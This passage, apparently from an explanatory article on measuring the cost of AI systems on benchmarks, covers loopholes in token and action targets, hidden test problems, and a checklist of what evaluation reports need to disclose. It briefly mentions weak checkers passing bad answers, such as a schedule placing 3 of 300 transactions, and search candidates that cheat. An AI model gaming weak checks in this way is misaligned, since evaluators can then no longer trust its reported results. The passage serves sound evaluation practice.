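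Targets in other units have loopholes too. A target in tokens favours a larger model that does more computation per token. A target in actions, like the count in ARC-AGI-3, does not limit how long a system reasons between moves. Astra used few actions, but its play cost $26,098 in the standard harness. A weak checker is a loophole under any target, as with the schedule that placed 3 of 300 transactions.

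The best protection is for an outsider to choose the problems after the company has frozen its system, and to keep them private. ARC Prize uses hidden puzzles for its official scores, though developers can still practise on similar ones.

### What a report has to disclose

To let readers split a fall in cost as in the invented example, a report needs to include:

- **Problems:** every problem tried, who chose them and when, and which ones failed.
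- **Tokens:** the number per attempt, with new, reread and output tokens counted separately, and the price list and its date.
- **Attempts:** how many the system made on each problem, including parallel ones inside a product, and the limit on each.
- **Human work:** hours spent on choosing and wording problems, writing checkers, steering the system and reading its answers.
- **Training:** the model's version, the date its training data ends, and any training on problems of the same kind.
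- **Harness:** the full prompt and code, and any changes made after the first results.
- **Comparison runs:** last year's system on this year's problems, this year's system on last year's, and a plain baseline with the same tokens.
- **Checking:** how accepted answers were audited, and how many the audit threw out.

Much of this is easy to provide. Oved and colleagues found that the logs of ordinary search runs already contain the token counts, and that storing one extra number per candidate, the share of the task it completed, would have saved them from re-running programs to detect cheating. Human hours are harder to provide because few teams record them as they work.
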